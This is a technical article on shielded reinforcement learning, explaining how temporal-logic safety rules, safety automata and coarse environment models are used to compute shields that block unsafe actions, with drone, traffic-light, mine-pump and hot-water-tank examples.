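# Shielded reinforcement learning: enforcing temporal-logic rules on an agent while it learns

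## Reinforcement learning and rules about what may happen over time

Shielded reinforcement learning is a method for training a software agent by trial and error without letting it break a fixed rule. A designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The designer then uses the rule and a coarse model of the agent's surroundings to compute a small program called a shield, which blocks any action that could lead to a violation, both during and after training. The method combines an agent from machine learning with a rule and a shield from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a system behaves as specified.

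### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, formulates the agent's goal as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. The agent has to use the rewards it gets to learn which actions are good.

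The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the paper that brought shields into reinforcement learning, write it as a tuple (S, s_I, A, P, R):

- S is a finite set of states, and s_I is the state in which the process starts.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- P is the transition function. For each state and action it gives a probability distribution over the next state.
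- R is the reward function. It assigns a number to each step from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid. The states are the cells and the actions are the four compass directions. The agent can choose to fly north from cell 4A, but because of a southwest wind, the drone reaches cell 4B only with probability p and hits the building at 5B with probability 1 − p.

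To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole run, and that number is the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The plain sum of rewards can be infinite in a task that never ends, so *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the discounted sum for such tasks. With discounting, a reward of 1 at every step of an endless task adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

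The agent does not know P or R at first, so it has to spend some of its time exploring (trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know) and the rest exploiting what it has found. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Where there are too many states for a table of estimates, a neural network can compute them instead, which is a form of function approximation.

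The proof that Q-learning finds the right values assumes that the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly, including dangerous actions such as driving a car off a cliff.

### Why a penalty does not prevent violations

An obvious way to discourage an agent from doing something is to attach a large negative reward to it. Könighofer and colleagues count this kind of reward shaping as one of three approaches to safe reinforcement learning, along with adding a separate cost function and blocking unsafe actions at run time. In one of their experiments, a drone must deliver a package without hitting buildings or a second drone. An agent trained with penalties alone eventually learned to avoid collisions, with about the same expected reward as a shielded agent, but it learned this by colliding during training.

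An agent cannot avoid crashing while it learns if the reward is its only source of information about danger, since it learns from a penalty only after receiving it. A neural network may generalise from a few crashes to similar situations, which reduces the number of crashes but does not eliminate them. As Alshiekh and colleagues point out, exploring without ever entering an undesirable state requires knowledge from outside the learning process. Crashes in a simulator may waste only computing time, but on a physical machine they can do real damage.

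The other trouble with penalties would remain even if learning were free. A penalty is a price, and an agent that maximises return will pay it when the rest of the bargain is good enough. Suppose a delivery earns 10, a crash costs 20 and ends the flight, and γ is 0.95. A short route between buildings takes 5 steps and ends in a crash 5% of the time, while a detour takes 15 steps and is perfectly safe. If the reward or penalty arrives at the end of the route, the expected returns are:

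- short route: 0.95⁵ × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20) ≈ 6.6
- detour: 0.95¹⁵ × 10 ≈ 4.6

So an agent that has learned perfectly takes the short route and crashes on 5% of its flights. Any penalty above about 70 would make the detour the better choice. But if the crash risk were 1%, the penalty would have to exceed about 390. The designer can't choose the right penalty without already knowing the risks and rewards that the agent is supposed to learn.

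Something similar happened in another drone experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, in which the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. Without a shield, the agent settled on the shortest and narrowest path, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car with a penalty and a restart for each crash into a wall, and without a shield it was still crashing at the end of the run. Some of those late crashes may be due to exploration, since the agent still chose its actions partly at random. Raising the penalty can also limit the reward an agent reaches. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the top reward, but an agent without the large penalties did.

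### Writing the rule down

A rule that is not part of the reward needs its own language. One such language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. LTL starts from propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "the light is green". A trace is an infinite sequence that records which propositions are true at step 0, step 1 and so on. Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives (¬ for not, ∧ for and, ∨ for or, → for implies) and with four temporal operators. The definitions below follow *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015).

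| Formula | Read as | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at step i and at every later step |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at step i or at some later step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step k, no earlier than i, and φ is true at every step from i up to k − 1 |

X and U are enough to define the other temporal operators. F φ is shorthand for "true U φ", and G φ is shorthand for ¬F¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

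Alshiekh and colleagues use the formula G(r ∨ X g) as an example. The part in brackets is true at a step if r is true at that step or g is true at the next one, and G means that this must hold at every step.

| Step | True propositions | r now? | g at the next step? | r ∨ X g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r | yes | no | true |
| 1 | none | no | yes | true |
| 2 | g | no | yes | true |
| 3 | g | no | no | false |
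| 4 | r | yes | not needed | true |

The failure at step 3 makes the whole formula false, and nothing that happens after step 4 can repair it. This rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation of it shows up after finitely many steps. If g had also been true at step 4, these five steps would have contained no violation, but they would not have proved the formula true, because the trace goes on forever. The risk arises at step 3, before the violation is visible, because once r is false there, the only way to keep the rule is to make g true at step 4.

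Formulas of this shape turn up in ordinary engineering. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, consider a traffic-light controller at a crossing of a highway and a farm road. Write h for "the highway has green", f for "the farm road has green" and p for "an emergency vehicle is approaching". Their three rules then become:

- G ¬(h ∧ f): the two roads never have green together.
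- G(p → (¬h ∧ ¬f)): when an emergency vehicle approaches, both lights are red.
- G(h → X ¬f) ∧ G(f → X ¬h): green never passes directly from one road to the other, so there is a step with both lights red in between.

Checking the first two requires looking at only a single moment, while checking the last one requires remembering the previous step. The first half of the last one is again G(r ∨ X g), where r means "the highway is red" and g means "the farm road is red".

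### Reactive systems and the aim of shielding

The traffic-light controller is an example of a reactive system, a machine that reads an input and produces an output at every step and never stops. A finite reactive system has a set of internal states, a function that gives the next state, and a function that gives the output. Some earlier techniques for run-time enforcement halted a program when it was about to break a rule, or held back its actions until they were known to be harmless. Bloem and colleagues rule out both approaches for reactive systems, because the lights have to show something at every step and the enforcing component has to act immediately, without knowing which inputs will come next.

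An agent following a policy acts as a reactive system that takes the state as input and outputs an action. A shield is another reactive system inside the agent's loop. It can sit before the agent and output a list of allowed actions, or sit after the agent and output the action that the environment receives.

Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a temporal-logic safety specification during both learning and execution. Satisfying it during learning is the harder part, because the rule must hold from the first episode. This excludes any method that needs violations as training data.

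The definition's restriction to safety properties also matters, as a small example from Wen and colleagues shows. An agent collects a reward of 10 for every step it spends in one state and nothing in another, and the rule is that it must eventually visit the second. This rule is a liveness property, meaning that no finite sequence of events can show it to be broken. Whatever time the agent plans for its visit, waiting one step longer gives a higher return, but waiting forever breaks the rule. So no policy with a finite memory is best among those that obey the rule.

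### Origins of the method

The idea of disabling events to keep a system within a rule is about thirty years older than the shielding paper. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) studied systems that generate events and asked when a supervisor could keep the sequence of events within a legal set. A supervisor can disable some events but not others, such as the breakdown of a machine, so they looked for the largest part of the legal set that no uncontrollable event leads out of. In their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, they call this solution "minimally restrictive" and illustrate it with a cat and a mouse in a maze, where the supervisor opens and shuts doors so that the two never meet but otherwise roam as freely as possible. Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for hardware designs too complex to verify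 in full. Their shield monitors a design's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when a critical rule requires it. In the same year, Wen and colleagues computed a permissive strategy, which leaves open many or all of the ways to satisfy an LTL formula against a hostile environment, and then used a variant of Q-learning to find the most rewarding behaviour within it. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the shield from Bloem's group to a learning agent, in a paper that appeared in 2017 and was presented at the AAAI conference in 2018. They say that the method of Wen and colleagues does not work with function approximation, which rules it out for complex settings, whereas a shield requires almost no information about how the agent learns. Könighofer and colleagues credit Nathan Fulton and André Platzer with independently developing a related scheme for continuous systems around the same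 time, using a theorem prover for verification.

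## Which temporal-logic rules a shield can enforce

At any point in a run, a shield has observed only finitely many events. This is enough to enforce a safety property, because every violation happens at a definite step, and the shield can wait to intervene until the last chance to prevent it. A shield can also force an agent to reach a goal eventually, but it has to block some actions even though the agent could still reach the goal after taking them.

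### Bad prefixes

*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2001) calls a finite sequence of events a bad prefix for a rule if every infinite trace that begins with it breaks the rule. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it begins with a bad prefix. Any extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so each violation of a safety property has a first step after which the rule will be broken whatever happens next. That step can come before the violation is visible. In one of the paper's examples, G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), a single step without p is already a bad prefix because q can't be both true and false at the next step.

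The simplest safety properties are invariants, which require the same condition to hold at every moment, such as "never collide" (G ¬collide). Alshiekh and colleagues point out that some earlier work on safe exploration used "safety" to mean only invariants. Temporal logic also covers rules that depend on past events. For example, if a valve has to stay closed for three seconds once it closes, whether it may open now depends on when it closed.

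Deadlines are safety properties too, although they sound like promises about the future. "Answer every request within five steps" becomes

G(request → (answer ∨ X answer ∨ XX answer ∨ … ∨ XXXXX answer))

A request followed by five steps, with no answer at any of the six, is a bad prefix.

All three kinds of rule need only the temporal operators G and X. This identifies them as safety properties, because any formula that uses no other temporal operators and applies negation only to single propositions is a safety property. Some formulas that fail this test also express safety properties. Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula does so is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the length of the formula.

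A liveness property such as F goal or GF charge ("recharge again and again") has no bad prefixes, since the agent may still satisfy it however long it has taken so far. Some rules combine safety and liveness. A trace can break "p until q" by making p false before q comes, which is detectable immediately, or by keeping p true forever while q never comes, which can't be detected from any finite prefix. A shield can enforce the safety part (p stays true as long as q has not come) in the ordinary way, but the liveness part, F q, needs a different method.

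### The hot-water tank

The running example of Alshiekh and colleagues is a tank that holds up to 100 litres of hot water. Water flows out at between 0 and 1 litre per second. It flows in at between 1 and 2 litres per second when the inlet valve is open, and not at all when the valve is closed. The heater's energy consumption depends on the water level in a way nobody knows beforehand, and the agent's job is to learn an efficient way of operating the valve. Meanwhile the tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must hold each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. With one step per second, the rule has four parts, which all have to hold:

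- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The first two are invariants. The third requires that if the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for two more steps, three in total. The fourth is the same rule with open and closed swapped.

A shield cannot work with the formula directly. It needs a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads one event per step and enters an error state when the rule is broken. For the two valve parts, the machine has to remember the current setting and how many more seconds it must last:

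| State | Next event: open | Next event: close |
|---|---|---|
| Start (nothing read yet) | Open, free | Closed, free |
| Open, free to change | Open, free | Closed, two to go |
| Closed, two to go | Error | Closed, one to go |
| Closed, one to go | Error | Closed, free |
| Closed, free to change | Open, two to go | Closed, free |
| Open, two to go | Open, one to go | Error |
| Open, one to go | Open, free | Error |
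| Error | Error | Error |

The machine has a start state because the formula does not specify whether the valve was open or closed before the first step. The sequence open, close, close, open moves the machine to "Open, free", then "Closed, two to go", then "Closed, one to go", and finally to the error state, because the valve stayed closed for only two seconds.

The two parts about the water level add no states. Alshiekh and colleagues divide the level into three bands (below 1, from 1 to 99, and above 99), and a reading in either outer band leads from any state directly to the error state. The automaton records only whether the rule has been broken so far. If the valve has just opened on a nearly full tank, the automaton is still in an ordinary state, even though the tank may be about to overflow. Predicting the overflow requires a model of how the level changes and a game played on that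 model, which later sections describe.

### How large the automaton can get

The deadline rule above needs one state for "no request waiting", five for a request with one to five steps left, and an error state. When separate rules are combined, their state counts multiply, so ten independent deadlines of this kind give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations of non-error states.

A single formula can require a much larger automaton. Kupferman and Vardi proved that for a safety formula of length n, an automaton that recognises all the bad prefixes needs at most 2^(2^O(n)) states, and for some formulas at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)). The upper bound comes from two exponential steps. The first translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states for the same event. This automaton can have exponentially many states in n. The second makes it deterministic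 by tracking the set of states it could be in, and the number of these sets can be exponential in the number of states.

The proof of the lower bound uses a rule that needs an automaton almost as large as the upper bound. A trace contains many words of n bits, then a marker, and the n symbols after the marker must form an n-bit word that did not appear before it. If every possible word has already appeared, the marker completes a bad prefix. To detect this, the automaton has to track which of the 2ⁿ words have occurred. The formula's length grows only with n², but for n = 5 there are already 32 words and about 4.3 billion sets of them.

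Such a rule is unlikely to be written for a water tank. Kupferman and Vardi also describe a smaller automaton for verification, which detects at least one bad prefix of every violation but may miss the earliest. For natural formulas, building it requires only the first exponential step. But it is nondeterministic, and the game used to compute a shield needs a deterministic automaton. Making it deterministic can add the second exponential step in the worst case.

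### Rules over numbers

The tank's formula mentions litres, whereas the propositions of ordinary LTL can only be true or false, which is why Alshiekh and colleagues chose bands for the level by hand. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields directly from formulas that contain numbers. LTL modulo theories replaces each proposition with a statement from a mathematical theory, such as a comparison between integers. In their example the environment picks an integer x at each step, the agent answers with an integer y, and the rule is

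G((x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x))

Suppose the inputs x are 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the agent outputs y values of 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four outputs are allowed. At the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because x is now 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only integer that satisfies both bounds.

There are infinitely many possible inputs, but they differ only in which comparisons the agent can still make true, so here they fall into three classes. If x is 8 or less, y can be above 9, at most x, or above x and at most 9. If x is 9, y can only be above 9 or at most 9. If x is 10 or more, y can be above x, at most 9, or above 9 and at most x. Rodríguez and colleagues compute such classes automatically and write an ordinary LTL formula about them, which a system can satisfy exactly when it can satisfy the original. A standard synthesis tool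 can then process this formula. At run time the shield looks up the class of the current x, finds a permitted combination of true and false comparisons, and calls an arithmetic solver for a value of y that produces it. The solver can also be set to return the value closest to the agent's own choice.

The method works for any theory in which a computer can decide whether any statement of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, …" is true, such as linear arithmetic over the integers or the reals. Some shortcuts make the shield stricter than necessary. For example, dropping the class "8 or less" gives a smaller formula that is still satisfiable exactly when the original is, because "8 or less" leaves the agent strictly more options than "9". But the shield then treats x = 0 as if it were 9 and overrides a harmless y = 2.

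The choice of theory can decide whether a shield exists. If y ≤ x in the example becomes y < x, and x is 5 and then 10, y must be above 9 and below 10. No integer satisfies this, so no shield can enforce the rule over the integers. Over the real numbers, the agent can always choose a valid y, such as 9.5 here. A designer may have trouble seeing why a longer rule fails like this, and *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) is about explaining why no shield exists as well as detecting that none does.

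Each comparison also uses values from only a single step. The formula cannot directly relate the current water level to the level one second earlier, so it cannot express the tank's physics in its current form.

The arithmetic takes time while the agent runs. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) put shields of this type on five trained agents in a two-dimensional navigation task. Collision rates fell from 0.2–0.6% to zero, but the shielded agents ran 31 to 40 times slower. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of actions, so most of that time was spent confirming choices that were already safe. Corsi and colleagues therefore verify the neural network in advance and switch the shield on only in regions where they could not prove its choices safe.

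### Why "eventually" has no minimally interfering shield

Suppose the rule is F goal and the agent can choose "wait" or "go" at every step, where "go" reaches the goal immediately. A minimally interfering shield blocks an action only if allowing it would mean the rule could no longer be guaranteed.

A minimally interfering shield fails to enforce the rule that the agent must eventually reach the goal. However many times the agent has waited, it can wait once more and still go at the next step, so the shield never blocks "wait". The agent can therefore wait forever and never reach the goal.

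A shield that enforces the rule must eventually block "wait", say after N waits in a row. A shield that blocks it after N + 1 waits also enforces the rule and interferes less. This is true for every N, so there is no least restrictive shield.

A shield can enforce a safety property by judging each step separately. Every trace that violates a safety property contains a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can fix. If the agent never takes a step after which the rule can no longer be guaranteed, its trace never contains a bad prefix and therefore satisfies the property. Judging steps separately isn't enough for liveness properties, because a run can violate one even when every step is acceptable.

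### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

The obvious fix is to set a deadline of N steps. "Reach the goal within 200 steps" is a safety property whose automaton is a counter, and a minimally interfering shield lets the agent act freely until it has just enough time left to reach the goal. The designer probably wants a deadline anyway, since few people would accept a delivery drone that could take arbitrarily long to arrive.

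Choosing the deadline is difficult. A short deadline leaves the agent little freedom, while a long one makes the counter, and therefore the game, larger. Sometimes no deadline can be guaranteed. For example, if gusts stop the drone's move with probability 0.1 at each attempt, the drone eventually gets through with probability 1, but a run of gusts could outlast any deadline. The designer would then have to accept some probability of missing the deadline.

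Signal temporal logic (STL) has deadlines built in. Its formulas describe real-valued signals, such as a robot's position, and its operators carry time windows: F[0,90] φ means that φ becomes true at some time in the next 90 time units. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce such rules on a learning robot that has to visit moving targets without knowing where they will go next. One of their rules is

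G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger 1 ∨ charger 2)

In an episode of 300 steps, the robot must visit one of two moving charging stations in every window of 90.

One method uses a control barrier function, a function b of the robot's state and the time that stays at or above zero as long as the rule can still be kept. Here b is the spare time, meaning the time left minus the worst-case travel time. Suppose the robot has 50 seconds left to reach a charger that is 20 metres away and can move at 0.2 metres per second. If the charger flees the whole time, the robot has to cover 30 metres. With a top speed of 1 metre per second and disturbances of up to 0.1, that takes 33.3 seconds, so b is 16.7. For several targets, the method first finds an order in which the robot can visit them all on time, adds up the distances, and uses the smallest spare time in the sequence. At each step, an optimiser looks for the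 smallest correction to the learner's chosen velocity that keeps b from falling too fast. The limit on how fast b may fall tightens as spare time runs out.

Yüksel and colleagues trained the robot with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The charging rule held in 99.56% of cases during learning. A harder rule, which involved a charger and two randomly moving targets where the robot had to stay for ten steps, held in 95.2%. The constrained robots earned less reward than an unconstrained one, which is unsurprising because they had to keep leaving the rewarding area.

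Those are good rates, but a shield in the sense of Alshiekh and colleagues would allow no misses. The misses come from a slack term ε, which lets the optimiser relax the condition when the robot physically can't meet it. A theorem bounds the resulting delay by ε/γ steps, where γ is a design constant. But the optimiser chooses ε at run time, so the theorem doesn't give a maximum delay in advance. The robot's dynamics are also very simple, because it can set its velocity in any direction. For a car, the travel-time estimate would have to include turning.

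### Keeping the goal within reach

Another approach is to set no deadline for reaching the goal and require the shield to guarantee less. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that cannot observe the full state of their environment. The rules require the agent to never enter certain bad states and to reach certain goal states with probability 1. The shield tracks the set of states the environment might be in and blocks any action after which no policy could satisfy both requirements. This keeps the agent out of dead ends, but Carr and colleagues state that it cannot force the agent to go to the goal.

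Reaching the goal also depends on the agent's policy. A policy is fair if, in any situation that recurs infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. Carr and colleagues prove that every fair policy that obeys the shield reaches the goal with probability 1. A learner that explores by giving each allowed action some positive probability is fair, so this guarantee applies to it as long as it obeys the shield.

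This guarantee sets no limit on the number of steps the agent takes to reach the goal. For example, an agent in a corridor might choose between two moves at each step and need ten correct moves in a row, with any wrong move sending it back to the start. If it prefers the wrong move and picks between the two at random 5% of the time, it makes the correct move with probability 0.025 and needs about 10¹⁶ steps on average to reach the goal. Once training ends and the agent always takes the action it rates highest, it may no longer be fair. Reaching the goal also requires a more accurate model than avoiding bad states does. To avoid bad states, the model only has to include every transition that can really happen. For reaching the goal, Carr and colleagues require the model to contain exactly those transitions, because a transition that can't happen could look like a way out of a dead end.

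If the agent can't be relied on to explore, the shield can push it toward the actions the rule requires. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) place a shield after an already trained stochastic policy. They use the rule and the graph of possible transitions to compute which actions are unsafe, which the agent may take only finitely often, and which groups of actions it has to keep using if it keeps returning to the states where they are available. The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. For each group of necessary actions, it counts how often the agent has passed up the chance to use them, adds γ times that count to their weights, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here γ is an enforcement parameter, not the discount factor. Finally, the shield removes any action whose probability has dropped to a threshold θ or below.

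Suppose the agent from the proof waits with probability 0.99. With γ = 0.1, the probability of "go" is about one half after ten waits. With θ = 0.05, the shield removes "wait" after 188 waits. So the shield does enforce "eventually", but the proof above still applies to it, because a smaller γ would interfere less and still work. Anand and colleagues prove that the interference can be made as small as one likes. For any length of history and any ε > 0, there are settings of γ and θ that keep the probability of every history that could still satisfy the rule within ε of its original value. However, a small γ makes the wait long. They designed the method for policies that have already been trained, so it doesn't answer how an agent would learn while the shield changes its action probabilities.

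### Recurring events and failing assumptions

An agent can satisfy many liveness rules only if the environment behaves in certain ways. GR(1) (Generalised Reactivity of rank 1) is a fragment of LTL that includes these conditions in the formula as assumptions. A GR(1) specification has the form "assumptions → guarantees". Each side can contain initial conditions, one-step rules under G, and recurring events written GF φ, so a typical specification requires some events to keep happening if certain others do. Synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of game states, while for full LTL it takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

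Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with assumptions that turn out to be false. Their first example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, and it must be off after a methane reading, because of the danger of explosion:

- G(highwater → X pump)
- G(methane → X ¬pump)

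No action can satisfy both of these guarantees if both readings occur together, so the specification assumes that they never do. If that assumption fails, an ordinary shield's behaviour is undefined.

Georgescu and colleagues' system checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, it pauses the agent, and a program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. A synthesis tool then tests whether the guarantees are still achievable. If they aren't, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment could break them, and the learning program uses that strategy to weaken the guarantees as well. In the mine, the system drops the assumption and changes the first guarantee to G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump). Logic alone doesn't determine which guarantee to weaken. Georgescu and colleagues chose the first because they judged pumping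 in methane to be the greater danger in a mine.

The agents trained for 200,000 steps in an environment where the assumption held, and were then tested in one that violated it. The learning agents in this table use DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network. Success means keeping the repaired guarantees.

| Controller | Success in training | Success in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
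| DQN without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| DQN, fixed shield for both guarantees | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| DQN, shield with repair | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules, no learning | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

The fixed shield failed because it let the agent's own action through whenever the guarantees conflicted. In the last two rows, both controllers kept the rules, and the learning agent did so at a clearly lower cost.

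The second test was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. In the test version, oxygen drained twice as fast once it fell to 48 units. The repair accounted for the faster rate and dropped the requirement to reach some of the divers. The submarine then never ran out of oxygen, whereas a shield built for the old rate and left unchanged almost never prevented this. Reward fell from 225 in training to 59 with the repair, but two methods based on constrained optimisation played very cautiously and earned only about 20.

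These results do not measure liveness. Success in Seaquest counts only the oxygen rule, because the shield cannot enforce the rescue of divers, and success in the mine counts only the two pump rules. Like the shield of Carr and colleagues, this one blocks actions that would make the recurring events impossible but leaves the agent to bring them about. Pausing the agent is also easier in a simulator than in a real mine, where the water keeps rising while the repair program searches.

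Georgescu and colleagues also tried adding a real liveness guarantee to the mine specification by requiring that high water always clears eventually. The synthesis tool rejected it because methane could stay forever and keep the pump off. They had to assume GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane), meaning that methane is absent for at least two consecutive steps infinitely often. This assumption is itself a liveness property, so no finite record can show that it has failed. The checker can only warn that the air has not cleared for a long time.

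## The model of the environment that a shield needs

A safety automaton enters its error state when the rule is broken, but the violation may have become unavoidable well before then. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. "Never go over the edge" is a simple invariant. But a car moving at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. At that speed, a car 30 metres from the edge has not yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid breaking it. To make the car brake in time, a shield needs a model of what can follow from each action.

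A shield doesn't need a model of the environment to enforce rules that mention only the agent's own actions. For example, the tank's valve has to hold each setting for three seconds, and the agent alone chooses the setting. In every non-error state of the valve automaton, at least one of "open" and "close" avoids the error state, so a shield can enforce this part of the rule using the automaton alone. A more complicated rule of this kind might contain dead ends, but searching the automaton would be enough to find them.

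The rules about the water level do need a model, because the level depends on how much water flows in and out.

### The formal definition

The model of Alshiekh and colleagues has two parts. One is an observer function f, which gives every state s of the MDP a label f(s) from some set L. The label contains whatever part of the state matters for the rule. The other is a safety automaton that reads one pair of a label and an action at each step. If it is in state qᵢ, the MDP is in state sᵢ and the agent takes action aᵢ, its next state is

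qᵢ₊₁ = δ(qᵢ, (f(sᵢ), aᵢ))

where δ is the automaton's transition function. The automaton is an abstraction of the MDP if it never enters its error state on any trace s₀a₀s₁a₁… that the MDP can produce.

There are two automata, each with its own error state. The model's automaton enters its error state when the environment does something the designer ruled out.

The definition requires the model to accept every sequence of events that can really happen, but allows it to accept sequences that never happen. The model contains no probabilities, so a gust of wind that comes once a year counts as much as one that comes every minute. Designers may not have enough data to estimate the probabilities, which Könighofer and colleagues mention as one practical reason for this worst-case view.

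### An abstraction of the water tank

For the tank, it is enough to use the water level rounded down to a whole litre as the label. If the label is k, the true level is at least k and less than k + 1, and the known flow rates limit what the label can be one second later:

| Valve | Inflow (litres per second) | Outflow (litres per second) | Change in level | Possible next labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
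| Open | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to +2 | k, k + 1, k + 2 |
| Closed | 0 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | k − 1, k |

The automaton needs a start state, an error state, and one state for each combination of the last label and the last valve setting. In the state "50, open", it accepts the labels 50, 51 and 52, and any other label leads to the error state. The labels run from 0 at the bottom of the tank to 100 at the top, so the automaton has about 200 states.

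The rule needs only three bands of water level, but a tank in the middle band may hold 2 litres or 98, and the shield has to treat these differently. The labels must be fine enough to predict a violation, which can take more detail than recognising one.

The thresholds that Alshiekh and colleagues report for their shield follow from this model. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, during which the level can rise by 6 litres, so the shield does not let the agent open it when the level is above 93 litres. Once the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the shield lets the agent close it only when the level is at least 4 litres.

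### What the model can leave out

The water level is a real number, so the tank has infinitely many states. A model with about 200 states is still enough, because each label stands for infinitely many levels and the automaton only has to allow for every level its labels stand for.

The model also contains nothing about the heater's energy consumption, although that is the only thing the agent is trying to learn about. For the delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues say that the shield's model can omit the temperature and the location of the destination. Because the model can leave out such features, a shield can be feasible even when the task is much too complicated to solve by formal methods.

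In some of the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield's model left out far more. In their driving simulation, the learner received the car's position and heading, while the shield's only input was which sides of the car were less than 60 pixels from a wall. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step, so it needs about 23 pixels to turn away from a wall straight ahead, and 60 pixels is enough room. In Seaquest, the learner received the whole screen, but the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board.

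Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a Python library, TempestPy. The user supplies a model containing only the features that matter for safety and writes the observer function, here called a "translation function", which maps each observation to a state of that model. In the simplest case the function copies the agent's coordinates, and for a coarser model it also rounds continuous values. The library then computes the shield and connects it to standard learning software. Pranger and Könighofer describe writing the model as the remaining requirement. They generate models automatically for their own collection of grid worlds, but for anything else the user has to decide what is irrelevant to safety and can get this wrong.

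### Two ways for the model to be wrong

Suppose the tank's designer cautiously assumes that up to 5 litres per second can flow in, when the true maximum is 2. The model still covers everything the tank can do, so the guarantee holds. But in the model the level can now rise by 15 litres in three seconds, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 84 litres instead of 93. If the heater uses the least energy when the tank is nearly full, the agent wastes energy to avoid an overflow that can't happen. With an assumed maximum of 33 litres per second, even an almost empty tank could overflow before the valve may close, and no shield exists.

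Suppose instead that the valve is worn and lets in 3 litres per second, while the maximum in the model is still 2. The shield lets the agent open the valve when the tank holds 93 litres. Three seconds later, 9 more litres may have flowed in, overflowing the 100-litre tank. The shield's safety proof is valid, but it relies on the incorrect maximum in the model.

The shield may also stop working after such an event. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. If the label jumps by 3 in one second, the model's automaton enters its error state, and the shield allows every action from then on. The agent could then break even the rule about holding the valve's setting, although that rule doesn't depend on the water.

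A designer who isn't certain of the model needs a plan for when it fails. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fallback, such as braking or landing, if the agent leaves the states that the shield can protect. When no action is safe enough, TempestPy's shield, if placed before the agent, allows only the least risky ones. But it calculates those risks from the same model, so this helps more with unlucky chance events than with errors in the model.

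Allowing too much is the better of the two errors. It reduces reward and may make the shield impossible to compute, but the designer finds that out before anything overflows.

### Wrong labels

A shield can fail even when its automaton is correct, because it relies on labels rather than on the world itself. Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield can keep the agent out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

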